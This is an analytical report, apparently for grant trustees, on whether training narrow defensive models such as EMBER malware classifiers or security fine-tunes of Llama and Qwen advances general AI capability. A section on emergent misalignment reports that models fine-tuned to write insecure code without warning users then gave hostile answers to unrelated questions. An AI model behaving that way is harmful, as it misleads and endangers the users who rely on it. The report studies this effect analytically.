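In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) reported savings from even less data. After training on about 2 million tokens of simple tasks, such as removing duplicates from a list, their models reached the usual loss with 55% of the ordinary text. They needed 67% of the usual computer code and, after about 10 million tokens of procedural data, 86% of the usual mathematics. The benefits were smaller but consistent in models with up to 1.3 billion weights. In tests on very small models, the gains vanished when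 the researchers shuffled the symbols in the procedural data, and accuracy dropped sharply when they shuffled the trained weights within each layer. Shuffling the weights doesn't change their overall size, so size alone could not explain the gains.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, used grids in which each cell changes according to its neighbours. A small random neural network set the rule for each grid, and the language model had to work out the rule to predict what came next. Models with 400 million to 3 billion weights were first trained on 164 million tokens of this data. In the main comparisons, they ended with 4–6% lower perplexity than the ordinary model and reached its final result 1.3 to 1.6 times faster. The effect on reasoning was less consistent. On school mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, the success rate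 rose only from 36.6% to 37.9%.

Most of these models trained on far less text than commercial ones do, so the early advantage might disappear with more training. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (*Logic Before Language*, 2026) trained models with 254 million weights on about 100 billion tokens of text. Training first on formal logic lowered the final perplexity by about 1%. Average accuracy on 17 tests of particular language skills rose from 77.3% to 87.4%, but they kept only tests on which at least one model trained first on symbolic data reached 80%. That choice favours pre-pretraining, so the 1% is probably the more reliable estimate of its general effect.

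### Doubts about the gains

Two replications in 2026 make the savings look much less dependable. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, repeated the bracket experiment in six European languages, with several bracket languages and two ways of dividing text into tokens, and ran every combination three times. Among their smallest models, 20 of the 48 combinations gained in all three runs, 6 lost in all three, and 22 gained in some runs and lost in others. English did best, with a consistent gain in seven of its eight combinations, so an experiment in English alone would have given an unusually favourable impression.

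Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, examined a different weakness, how developers choose the starting weights. They reproduced one of Lee and colleagues' experiments and found a 5.4% reduction in perplexity. They then made the random starting numbers in the embedding table smaller. This alone improved the ordinary model by 9%, and the cellular-automaton data no longer gave any advantage. At least in that experiment, the first stage seems to have compensated for a poor starting point that the developers could have fixed directly.

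Stern and colleagues also gave both kinds of model the same total computing budget. Replacing some of the text with brackets, cellular automata, an artificial language for looking up names, or computer code never lowered the loss on text. This was true for a model with 881 million weights trained on 50 billion tokens, and even when only 100 million tokens of text were available, because repeating the text helped more than replacing it. A few scores on other benchmarks improved at the smallest budgets, but a first stage of training on ordinary text gave similar improvements.

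Their results were more favourable to pre-pretraining when they left the first stage out of the training budget, which is the comparison that matters to the trustees. Pre-pretraining then helped models that trained on 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but with the best starting weights, the gain had disappeared by a billion tokens. Developers of leading language models train on trillions of tokens, so if the pattern continues, a free set of narrow weights would help them very little. The main uncertainty is model size, because Lee and colleagues reported gains at 3 billion weights and Stern and colleagues tested no model above 1 billion.

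Stern and colleagues also measured interference, in which learning one task damages performance on another. The models got worse at predicting the brackets, automata or code they had just learned as soon as training on text began. Mixing the same data in throughout training prevented this, but did not reliably improve the models' results on text. A model could lose the ability to match brackets while keeping some useful internal mechanisms, as the work on attention heads suggests. Stern and colleagues doubt that much survives, because the models also got worse at code, which shares many words with ordinary text.

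### From bracket data to defensive tools

The inner layers of a finished narrow classifier can be used for language only after somebody takes them out, builds a language model around them and trains that model on text. The language skill comes from the text, and at best the narrow training reduces how much text the model needs. So even the most favourable of these results do not show that the classifier itself is more general than it looks.

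A malware classifier would also be an odd first stage for training a language model. Language models have benefited from first stages that trained them to predict missing or upcoming symbols, or to write out the result of a procedure. Many classifiers learn from a single label per file, which does much less to make them represent how each part of the file relates to the rest. A finished classifier may also have trained for too long, since it has usually had as much training as its own task requires. In Hu and colleagues' smaller models, training on about 30 million tokens of brackets worked best, and beyond a certain point more brackets made language learning worse. Long training needn't always be a problem, since Papadimitriou and Jurafsky trained their music networks to convergence and still found a benefit.

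More importantly, a developer of general AI who wants the benefit of bracket data can write a short program to generate as much as the model needs, in the right format and for a network of the right shape. The developer would gain nothing from seeking out a hospital's malware classifier unless a model could learn something from malware that it couldn't learn from brackets. A published discovery about training data could matter more than the classifier, for example if a defence team found that simulated network traffic made language models learn much faster. The trustees' assumption is therefore fairly safe for the skills of a finished classifier, but it doesn't cover what its developers might learn about training.

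The closest test on data from one of the three defensive fields used proteins. Chiang and Lee trained one of their Transformers on 36 million tokens of amino-acid sequences, the chains that make up proteins. It averaged 0.55 on the English tasks, against 0.54 for a model with no first stage and 0.58 for one first trained on random tokens. They suspected that the protein alphabet was too small, leaving most of the embedding table unused. An artificial language with only 50 symbols had the same problem, and copying the trained embeddings into the unused places largely fixed it. This did not help the protein model, so they concluded that the problem was in the data. They tested one small model with a single random seed for each task, so the result can't settle the question for the much larger protein models that came later. *Can linguists better understand DNA?* (2024) mainly examines the reverse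 question, whether skill with English sentences carries over to DNA.

None of these experiments used malware or network traffic, so the question is untested for both. Some positive transfer would not be surprising, because functions in a program call one another and return in nested order, like brackets, and many network messages come in pairs of request and reply. But Java also has nested structure, and training on it helped Papadimitriou and Jurafsky's frozen LSTMs far more than it helped Chiang and Lee's Transformers. A researcher could test this for malware by moving a malware model's inner layers into a language model and comparing it with models that started from random and shuffled weights, over several seeds. At the scale Chiang and Lee used, each run took about three days on a single graphics card.

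## Experiments on general models fine-tuned for one task

If the applicants build their malware detector by fine-tuning a language model, they start from a model that can already reason and write code. The base model remains unchanged, so the detector's weights add to general capability only if the detector is better than the base model at tasks unrelated to malware. Researchers can check this by giving both models the same tests on unrelated tasks. The detector may do worse, because new training disrupts weights that older skills depend on. It may also do better, which seems to depend more on what the model has to write during training than on how narrow the subject is.

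### What fine-tuning changes

Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. In full fine-tuning, the training program can change every number in every matrix. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper method that leaves an original matrix W alone and trains a correction to add to it:

new matrix = W + BA

B is tall and thin, A is short and wide, and multiplying them gives a matrix the same size as W. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes 16,777,216 numbers. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses a rank of 8 for matrices of about this width, which would give B 8 columns and A 8 rows. The developers would then train only 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the original total. The low rank limits the correction, because every row of BA must be a mixture of the same eight rows of A. B usually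 starts at zero, so the copy is identical to its base until training begins. *LoRA* (2021) reports that the method can cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of 10,000 for GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights.

Developers also choose what the model learns from. In supervised fine-tuning, they supply questions with good answers, and training makes those answers more probable. The loss for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the supplied answer. That answer might be one word for a malware detector or several pages of working for a mathematics problem.

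In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more probable. A widely used version called GRPO has the model write a group of answers to each question and gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight answers are wrong, none is better than the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. Reinforcement learning therefore depends on a base model that already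 succeeds some of the time.

### Loss of general skill

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old skills when a model trains on something new. In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained models with about 1 to 7 billion weights on five writing tasks in turn, such as simplifying text and writing headlines. The models improved at the tasks but got worse at general tests. The largest BLOOMZ model they trained, with 7.1 billion weights, fell from 59.2% to 49.2% on reasoning and from 48.8% to 33.1% on reading comprehension. Its knowledge score fell from 33.1% to 25.6%, barely above the 25% that guessing would get on a test with four options per question.

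Larger BLOOMZ models lost more knowledge than smaller ones, though the smallest model's score started at only 27.2% and had little room to fall. Earlier training on varied instructions seemed to reduce losses. LLaMA's reasoning score fell from 58.7% to 40.4%, while the score for Alpaca, which is LLaMA after such training, fell only from 60.1% to 53.7%.

A malware project would probably train on one subject rather than five tasks in a row. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) tested something closer to this in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 2, a model with 7 billion weights, on programming and mathematics, then tested them on common sense and school science. After training on programming questions and answers, full fine-tuning averaged 41.4% on those tests, against 50.9% for LoRA with a rank of 64.

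The LoRA copy also learned less. After four passes through the data, it solved 41.7% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, while full fine-tuning reached 49.7% at its best. Raising LoRA's rank to 256 closed that gap and still caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning. The methods differed little when trained on mathematics, and after 16 passes the general scores were 56.7% for LoRA at rank 256 and 55.9% for full fine-tuning. Forgetting tended to get worse with longer training.

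However, LoRA does not always prevent forgetting. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) describes training RoBERTa, an older language model, to label whether one sentence follows from another. With a high learning rate, LoRA copies forgot more than fully fine-tuned ones. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) also reports a substantial drop in old skills under ordinary LoRA. Penalising changes that would disturb those skills recovered about four percentage points, so a developer who wants a narrow copy to stay generally useful can reduce the forgetting.

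Forgetting is mildly reassuring for the trustees, because a fine-tuned copy that gets worse at everything except malware has not advanced general capability. The copy hasn't reduced general capability either, since everyone still has the base model.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

How much a model forgets depends heavily on the training method. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used either reinforcement learning or supervised training to teach copies of a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion weights mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They tried dozens of settings for each method so that they could compare copies with equal skill at the new task. Reinforcement learning left scores on unrelated benchmarks nearly unchanged, whereas supervised training lowered them. The difference was largest in mathematics.

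They trace this to how far a copy's answers move away from its base's. For a given question, they measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = sum over possible answers of p₀ × log(p₀ ÷ p)

Here p₀ is the probability that the base model assigns to an answer, and p is the copy's probability for the same answer. The result is zero if the two models agree on every probability, and grows as they diverge. Shenfeld and colleagues averaged this over questions from the new task, so they did not need to know which old skills were at risk. A curve based on this average explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among their language models.

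A small experiment with handwritten digits shows why reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning differ. The model had to label each image, and any even digit counted as correct for an even number. If the model labels a 4 as "4", the answer is already correct, so reinforcement learning doesn't need to change the model. A supervised dataset might instead require "2" for every even number, which is just as correct but far from what the model would have answered.

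Shenfeld and colleagues then worked out which correct labels were closest to the base model's own answers. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) similarly reports that language models forget much less in supervised training if developers keep refreshing the examples with the model's own answers as it learns. Forgetting therefore depends mainly on whether the training answers resemble what the model would have written anyway.

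The trustees therefore can't rely on a fine-tuned model becoming narrow by forgetting what else it can do. If the applicants use reinforcement learning, their detector will probably keep most of the base model's general skills, and anything it gains will add to them.

### Gains from training on mathematics

Mathematics is the best-studied case of narrow training that might improve general skill. Huan, Li and colleagues (*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, 2025) evaluated more than 20 publicly available models that were good at mathematics. Most failed to carry their gains over to other subjects, but models trained by reinforcement learning carried over more than those trained on examples.

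They then ran a controlled experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base, which has 14 billion weights and had not yet been tuned to follow instructions. They trained two copies only on mathematics. One learned from worked solutions by a larger model, while the other wrote its own solutions and earned a reward for each correct final answer. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, later trained copies of the same base model on the same collection of mathematics data. In each cell below, the first percentage comes from Huan and colleagues and the second from Cheng, Huang and colleagues.

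| Test | Base model | Copy trained on examples | Copy trained by reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 / 75.5 | 85.0 / 87.7 | 87.8 / 87.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | 42.6 / 42.4 | 55.9 / 56.1 | 57.7 / 47.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 / 29.4 | 21.9 / 18.8 | 40.6 / 35.3 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 / 54.3 | 68.6 / 61.8 | 65.4 / 66.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 / 66.2 | 42.3 / 22.0 | 70.0 / 59.6 |
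| HaluEval (spotting false content) | 35.7 / 35.8 | 2.3 / 0.0 | 40.7 / 29.1 |

Both groups found that reinforcement learning on mathematics made the model better at programming, science and planning. These skills are central to general capability, so the copy trained this way was more generally capable than its base, which matters to the trustees. The copy trained on examples improved at science and planning but got worse at programming and at following instructions.

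The sizes of these effects are much less certain than their directions. The same base model scored 10.7% on the planning test in one laboratory and 54.3% in the other, so its gain from reinforcement learning was either 55 points or 12. The difference must come mainly from how the researchers ran the test. The zero on HaluEval also looks suspicious. Random answers to its yes-or-no questions would score about half, so the model probably stopped replying in a form that the scoring program could read.

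The choice of base model matters too. Cheng, Huang and colleagues gave the same mathematics training to Gemma 3, a model with 12 billion weights that Google had already tuned to follow instructions. Reinforcement learning improved its MATH500 score by only two points. Its programming score on LiveCodeBench barely changed, its planning score fell by about four points, and its advanced science score fell by about two.

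The advantage of reinforcement learning over supervised training on examples is also less clear than the table suggests. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that reinforcement learning usually uses more data, in their case eight attempts at each problem instead of one correct solution. When they gave supervised training the same number of attempts, including wrong ones, it improved general reasoning at least as much as reinforcement learning did. The best mixture took 90% of its solutions from a copy of the model that had already been through reinforcement learning, so the supervised copy was partly learning from the results of reinforcement learning. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) also argues that plain supervised training can match reinforcement learning when given suitable data.

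*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) adds that many comparisons have measured whether models keep old skills rather than whether they gain new ones. A promise to use only supervised training would therefore not be enough to show the trustees that a project avoids advancing general capability, particularly if the training examples contain long reasoning.

### How much of the gain is new skill

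A base model, trained only to predict text, often fails a test because it doesn't answer in the required format. Any training that gets it to answer properly can then look like a large gain in reasoning. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a model trained to find counterexamples to mathematical claims. Its score on MATH500 rose from 13% to 55% after supervised training and to 65% after reinforcement learning. The paper attributes part of the rise to format, because the base model scored badly largely because it didn't follow the answer template.

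The same thing probably inflates the results of Hou and colleagues. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised their Qwen 2.5 model's average score on twelve tests of general reasoning from 33.8% to 43.8%. Three of the tests account for about four-fifths of that gain. On one of them, MMLU-Pro, the score rose from 9.2% to 45.7%, but most of its questions have ten options, so the base model was doing no better than guessing. On another of the twelve, which the base model could already answer, the score rose only from 34.7% to 34.8%.

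Gains are much smaller when the starting model can already answer questions. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 publicly available models, which developers had trained by reinforcement learning, with the models they started from. Nearly all of the starting models had already been tuned in some way. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the subjects used for training and fell by 3.2 points in others. Changes outside the training subjects varied widely, from a gain of 24 points for one model to a loss of 28 for another.

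Their controlled experiment is easier to interpret. They took a model with 1.5 billion weights that had already learned to write long reasoning, and trained one copy on 40,000 mathematics problems and separate copies on code and on other subjects. The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points on mathematics and lost 1.8 points elsewhere, because its losses on medical, legal, financial and factual questions outweighed its gains in programming. When they repeated the mathematics training on a Llama model with 3 billion weights, it gained 6.5 points on mathematics and 1.4 points elsewhere. So transfer can still be positive in a model that follows instructions, but it is much smaller than in raw base models.

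Training may also make a model's existing skills more reliable without expanding what it can do. Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested this by letting models try each problem up to 1,024 times. On problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), reinforcement learning raised the chance of success on a single attempt from 15.7% to 33.5%. But given all 1,024 attempts, the base model solved 90% of the problems and the trained copy only 83%, because the trained copy no longer found some correct answers that the base model produced rarely.

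Sorting the answers by method showed the same narrowing. The base model used an average of 3.2 methods per question across 16 attempts, and the trained copy used 2.7. About 13% of the trained copy's answers used a method that hadn't appeared in the base model's 16 attempts, although the base model might have used it given more attempts. The pattern also reversed on BoxNet, a puzzle the base model almost never solved, where reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the success rate within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

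I don't think it matters much for the trustees whether the model had the skill before fine-tuning, because making that skill dependable would still count as advancing general capability. A model that solves a problem on the first attempt is far more useful than one that solves it once in a thousand attempts, especially if nobody can tell which attempt is correct.

However, a general developer may not need data from a defence project to bring out these skills. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares training on mathematics with training on ordinary chat, using a separate model to score the chat answers. Both produced nearly the same gains in mathematics and programming. If ordinary chat brings out these skills almost as well as mathematics does, a malware dataset may offer little that other data doesn't.

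### Transfer from puzzles and code

The best evidence of real transfer comes from logic puzzles, which look even narrower than malware detection. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) trained a model with 7 billion weights on these puzzles, first from examples and then by reinforcement learning, with no mathematics at either stage. The model then solved 36% of the problems in a hard mathematics benchmark within 32 attempts, up from 16%. Some of the gain could still come from learning the format, but the paper proposes that puzzles and mathematics share operations such as forming a hypothesis, checking it and going back when it fails.

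*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) suggests a limit to this transfer. Models trained on artificial tasks carried over a preference for certain strategies to mathematics, but they still needed training on mathematics itself to carry out those strategies accurately. Cheng, Huang and colleagues build the same distinction into a mathematical model, in which a language model first picks a strategy and then uses it to write an answer. Reinforcement learning favours strategies that earned rewards in training, so performance improves on new tasks that need those strategies and gets worse on tasks that need strategies training suppressed. This would explain why the same mathematics training can improve performance on programming and harm it on other tasks.

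The subject a model is trained on also affects where the gains appear. Hu, Zhu and colleagues found that training on mathematics or code improved performance in both, but not on medical, legal or financial questions. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) compares six subjects and finds that mathematics, code and science readily improve after training in other subjects. It suggests that this is because models have already been trained on so much material in these three subjects. Malware analysis involves reading code, so any transfer from it would probably reach programming first. That would be unwelcome, because programming is one of the skills that general AI companies most want to improve.

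Still, those companies have better ways to improve it than borrowing a security tool. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) reports that training on a random mixture of six subjects beat training on any one of them, for every subject tested.

Code may also help at an earlier stage, when developers first train a model on broad data. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) describes work by Aryabumi and colleagues, who trained models on different mixtures of text and code and tested their reasoning and language skills. They kept the total amount of data fixed, so adding code meant removing text. An improvement would therefore show that the code helped more than the text it replaced, but a decline might be due to the missing text. The paper adds experiments that increase the amount of code while keeping the amount of text the same. All these experiments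 involve training a new general model, which few defensive projects would attempt. They matter to the trustees mainly if a project releases a large collection of code that general developers could add to their own data.

### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave some hostile or dangerous answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the effect in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* as broad but uneven, since a model may answer one question badly and another normally.

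The researchers looked for the cause in the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing a question. Fine-tuning had shifted the activations for training questions and unrelated test questions in overlapping directions. The researchers could also use the original model's activations, from before fine-tuning, to partly predict which test questions the fine-tuned model would answer badly. This suggests that the training altered something the two kinds of question already shared.

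Emergent misalignment shows that fine-tuning on narrow data can have broad effects. It does not show that narrow data add general capability, because a model needs no new skill to give a hostile answer. The base model's training data already included plenty of hostile text, and the model could have produced similar answers if a user had asked. Fine-tuning changed how often such answers appear when nobody asks for them. To show a gain in capability, researchers would have to find tasks at which the misaligned copy succeeds more often than the base model.

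A malware detector with this problem could therefore be capability-neutral and still unsafe to use. The risk is greatest if the detector also writes explanations or advice, because one that outputs only a label has no way to give a hostile answer. Trustees who fund a model that learns to write about malicious code have good reason to ask for tests of how it answers ordinary questions too.

### Training to label and training to reason

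The experiments suggest that training a model to label is much less likely to raise its general capability than training it to reason at length. A yes-or-no label contains at most one bit of information, so the labels on a million files contain at most 125 kilobytes about which ones are malicious. If the developers also replace the last layer with one that outputs only a label, the fine-tuned copy can't write text, and the experiments on forgetting give no reason to expect its inner layers to be better than the base model's.

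The amount of information in the training signal can't be the whole explanation, though. A reward for a correct answer is also just one bit, and reinforcement learning on these rewards produced some of the broadest gains. The difference is that the model writes out its reasoning before it receives the reward, and training strengthens whatever reasoning led to success. Checking a step or trying another approach is useful in many subjects, unlike the label "malicious", which is useful in only one.

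A detector's output doesn't show which kind of training its developers used. A team could train the model with reinforcement learning to reason through the code for several pages, then hide everything except the final word. The output would look the same as that of a model trained to answer immediately, but the model that reasons would be much more likely to have improved at programming.

Training a model to reason plausibly advances its general capability more than training it to label does, but this is not firmly established. None of these studies took one base model, trained one copy to label and another to reason about the same files, and compared them on unrelated tests. The argument that labelling is harmless rests partly on how little information a label contains and partly on forgetting, which researchers have mostly measured on other kinds of task. Luo and colleagues, for example,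 trained their models to write short texts. The evidence on reasoning is stronger because several groups have found transfer to programming or mathematics, but their models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and differences in format make the gains hard to measure.

There is even less evidence about training a model for long tasks, such as investigating an intrusion over hundreds of steps. *Where and What to Reward?* covers only single answers. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model to use software tools and found its other scores nearly unchanged, but choosing the right tool for a request is a much smaller task than running an investigation. An agent that investigates intrusions would have to plan, write commands and recover from mistakes, all of which are useful outside security. Training a model to do this would probably improve its other abilities too, but these experiments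 don't measure by how much.

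## Malware classifiers: how they are built and what they add

The malware classifier the trustees have in mind is a well-established kind of tool. Security teams have used narrow machine learning to detect malware for decades, according to the *Issue Brief* on cyber defence from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers. Many newer security tools are built on general language models instead, but they mostly do other jobs, such as summarising threats or working out what a suspicious program does.

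### From a file to a score

The best-documented classifiers use EMBER, a public dataset that the security company Endgame released in 2018. *EMBER* (2018) describes 1.1 million malicious, harmless and unlabelled Windows programs. Endgame couldn't legally distribute the harmless programs, so it published features, which are numbers computed from each file without running it. *RawMal-TF* (2025) lists the main types as file header entries, counts of each byte value, the size and permissions of each section, text such as web addresses, and the Windows functions the program calls. One feature is entropy, which measures how random the bytes look. High entropy can mean somebody has compressed or encrypted the code to hide it.

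The latest version of EMBER turns every Windows program into 2,568 numbers. A method called gradient boosting then builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. Every file has a running score F, which gives the probability p that the file is malicious:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−F)

A tree asks questions about the features, such as whether a section's entropy is above some value, and sorts the files into groups called leaves. Each leaf then adds a number to the score of every file in it:

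addition = learning rate × sum of (y − p) ÷ sum of p(1 − p)

Here y is 1 for a malicious file and 0 for a harmless one. Suppose a leaf contains 90 malicious files and 10 harmless ones, all with p = 0.5. The errors add up to 90 × 0.5 − 10 × 0.5 = 40, and the sum in the denominator is 100 × 0.25 = 25. With a learning rate of 0.1, the leaf adds 0.16 to F, which raises p to about 0.54, and later trees start from that value.

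In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) used 500 decision trees with up to 64 leaves each. The trained model therefore contains at most 32,000 leaf values and about as many questions, so a developer who copied it would get only a list of useful questions about Windows files.

The owner still has to choose how high a probability should raise an alarm. To limit false alarms to 1% of harmless files, the owner scores a large set of harmless files and sets the threshold at the score that only 1% of them exceed. With that limit, the main EMBER2024 detector caught 94.48% of the malware in its test set. The set had 303,000 malicious and 303,000 harmless files, so the detector caught about 286,000 malicious files, missed about 17,000 and raised about 3,000 false alarms.

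A hospital would get many more false alarms for each malicious file caught, because almost all of its files are harmless. If it scanned 100,000 new files and 100 were malicious, the same detector would catch about 94 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms. This is why many users want a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. The original EMBER model detected more than 92.99% of malware at that limit, according to *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026). The two detection rates come from different files and thresholds, so they don't show whether detection has improved.

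MalConv, a neural network published shortly before EMBER, learns directly from a file's raw bytes instead of hand-made features. In the 2018 comparison, boosted trees with untuned settings beat it. Teams that feed raw bytes to a neural network need a better way to process long sequences, and that need led to the Hrrformer. Boosted trees avoid this problem because feature extraction reduces a file of any length to a fixed set of 2,568 numbers. A proposal to boost trees on EMBER features is therefore safer for the trustees to fund than a proposal to read raw bytes with a new architecture.

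### Performance on new malware

Joyce and colleagues collected 3.2 million files in six formats, including Android apps and PDFs, that first reached VirusTotal, a service that runs about 70 antivirus products on each file, between September 2023 and December 2024. They labelled a file malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it and harmless if none did after a later scan, and they discarded the files in between. A classifier trained on these files therefore learns to reproduce the verdicts of existing products, and its detection rate is measured without the most doubtful files.

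The detector was trained on the first 52 weeks of files and tested on the next 12. Accuracy remained high, which suggests that the features still work after the files have changed for a few weeks, but a 12-week test can't show how accurate the detector would be after a year.

Two smaller tests were harder. One used 2,709 malicious files from 75 families (groups of related malware) that did not appear in the training data. The other used 6,315 malicious files that every product on VirusTotal had missed at first. The researchers measured average precision, roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over a range of thresholds. It was 0.997 on the full test set, 0.90 on the new families and 0.57 on the files that had evaded detection.

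The result for new families probably exaggerates the decline. Average precision falls when malware is rarer, even if the detector is just as good at distinguishing malicious files from harmless ones, and malware made up half of the full test set but less than 1% of the new-family test. The evasive files were harder to classify. Malware made up about 2% of that test, more than in the new-family test, yet average precision was still much lower. The chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one does not depend on how rare malware is, and it fell from 99.7% on the full test set to 95.4% on the evasive files.

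CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a trade-off between a detector's accuracy and its resistance to attackers who alter their files to evade it. Hardening a model often stops it from using patterns that attackers can fake, but some of those patterns also help it recognise new malware. Developers can respond with new labelled files, better features or a second, different kind of detector, none of which requires a better general model.

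The EMBER dataset may have influenced AI research more than any classifier trained on it. Its makers hoped it would do for malware detection what benchmarks had done for computer vision, where one led to AlexNet. Researchers have since cited the original paper more than 600 times. Joyce and colleagues sorted a sample of the citing papers by topic, with help from a language model, and found that 6.9% were about machine-learning architectures or algorithms. Most of the others studied how to attack or defend security models, surveyed the field, or presented new datasets. I take this as mildly good news for the trustees. The share of papers whose methods general developers adopted is presumably much smaller than 6.9%.

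### Security models built on general ones

The networking company Cisco took a different approach with Foundation-Sec-8B (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025, *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*). Its researchers started from Llama 3.1, a general language model with 8 billion weights that Meta had released for others to adapt, and continued training it to predict text, this time using security documents. From 4 TiB of raw web content, they kept about 25 GiB of text, or 5.1 billion tokens.

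One of their filters was a small classifier that decided whether a document was about security. Its developers trained it on 26,000 documents that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had labelled, so its lineage includes a general model even though its task is simple. A trustee who asked only which base model the filter used would miss this.

Further training improved the model at some security tasks and made it slightly worse at general knowledge. Its accuracy at matching descriptions of software vulnerabilities to the type of weakness involved rose from 63.0% to 72.0%. It gained about four points on a threat-intelligence quiz, stayed level on a third security test and lost about one point on a fourth. Its score on MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects, fell from 61.7% to 59.3%.

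Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues then turned it into a model that could chat and follow instructions (*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, 2025). They compared it with Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1. The scores below are percentages.

| Test | Meta's chat model | Cisco's chat model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 67.9 | 60.2 |
| BigBenchHard (reasoning) | 72.5 | 67.7 |
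| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.5 | 81.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 86.4 | 84.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 79.1 | 81.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (quality of chat answers) | 24.5 | 35.5 |
| CTIBench-RCM (matching weaknesses) | 55.8 | 69.2 |
| SecBench (security knowledge) | 72.3 | 68.5 |

Cisco's model did worse on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, but better at following instructions and at chat. Security text probably didn't cause those two gains, because the team had decided not to teach the model new security knowledge at this stage. It emphasised varied examples and tests of which answers people preferred. So the comparison is partly between two companies' methods for making a chat model.

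So a security project can involve ordinary work on general capability. A grant for a "security model" might pay for better ways to teach language models to follow instructions, which general developers could also use. In this case the result was far from the leading edge. Google's Gemma 3, with half as many weights, scored 42.5 on AlpacaEval 2 in the same comparison.

Cisco later added a version that writes out its reasoning. The company's incident-response team helped develop and adopt it, according to *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026). Training a model to reason at length is the training most likely to carry over to other subjects, so the trustees should check the general scores of a model like this more closely than those of the first version.

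Small teams can adapt general models too. According to its model card, *CyberSecQwen-4B*, an entry in a hackathon run by the chip maker AMD, is built on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a general chat model with 4 billion weights. The news site NeuronFeed reports that the developers used LoRA with a rank of 64 and went through the data ten times. The data included public records from 2021 that link vulnerabilities to types of weakness, and artificial questions and answers about security. The developers wanted a model that would fit on a 12 GB consumer graphics card, so that an organisation could keep its data on its own machines. They also designed the training so that the model would not become narrower by forgetting how to follow instructions.

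They report a score of 66.6% for matching weaknesses, close to the 69.2% that Cisco reports for a model twice the size. Their claim to beat Cisco's model on a threat-intelligence quiz is weaker, because it depends on whose score for Cisco's model is right. They report 58.7% for their own model and 50.0% for Cisco's, but Cisco reports 64.4% for its model on the same quiz.

CyberSecQwen-4B and Cisco's models answer questions about written descriptions of threats and vulnerabilities. They were not designed to classify files as malicious or benign, so they can't replace a detector trained on EMBER.

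### Explaining what a file does

Analysts often need more than the probability that a program is malicious. They may need to know whether it steals passwords, spreads to other machines or encrypts a hospital's records. Joyce and colleagues trained boosted trees to predict such behaviours. On average across 92 behaviours, fewer than one in ten of the files predicted to have a behaviour were labelled with it. They attribute this partly to the small number of examples that many labels had.

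Analysts usually answer these questions by reverse engineering, working out what a program does from its machine code. A decompiler turns that code into something closer to what a programmer would write, but somebody still has to read it. General language models can already read code, and the Frontier Model Forum lists interpreting decompiler output among the models' defensive uses.

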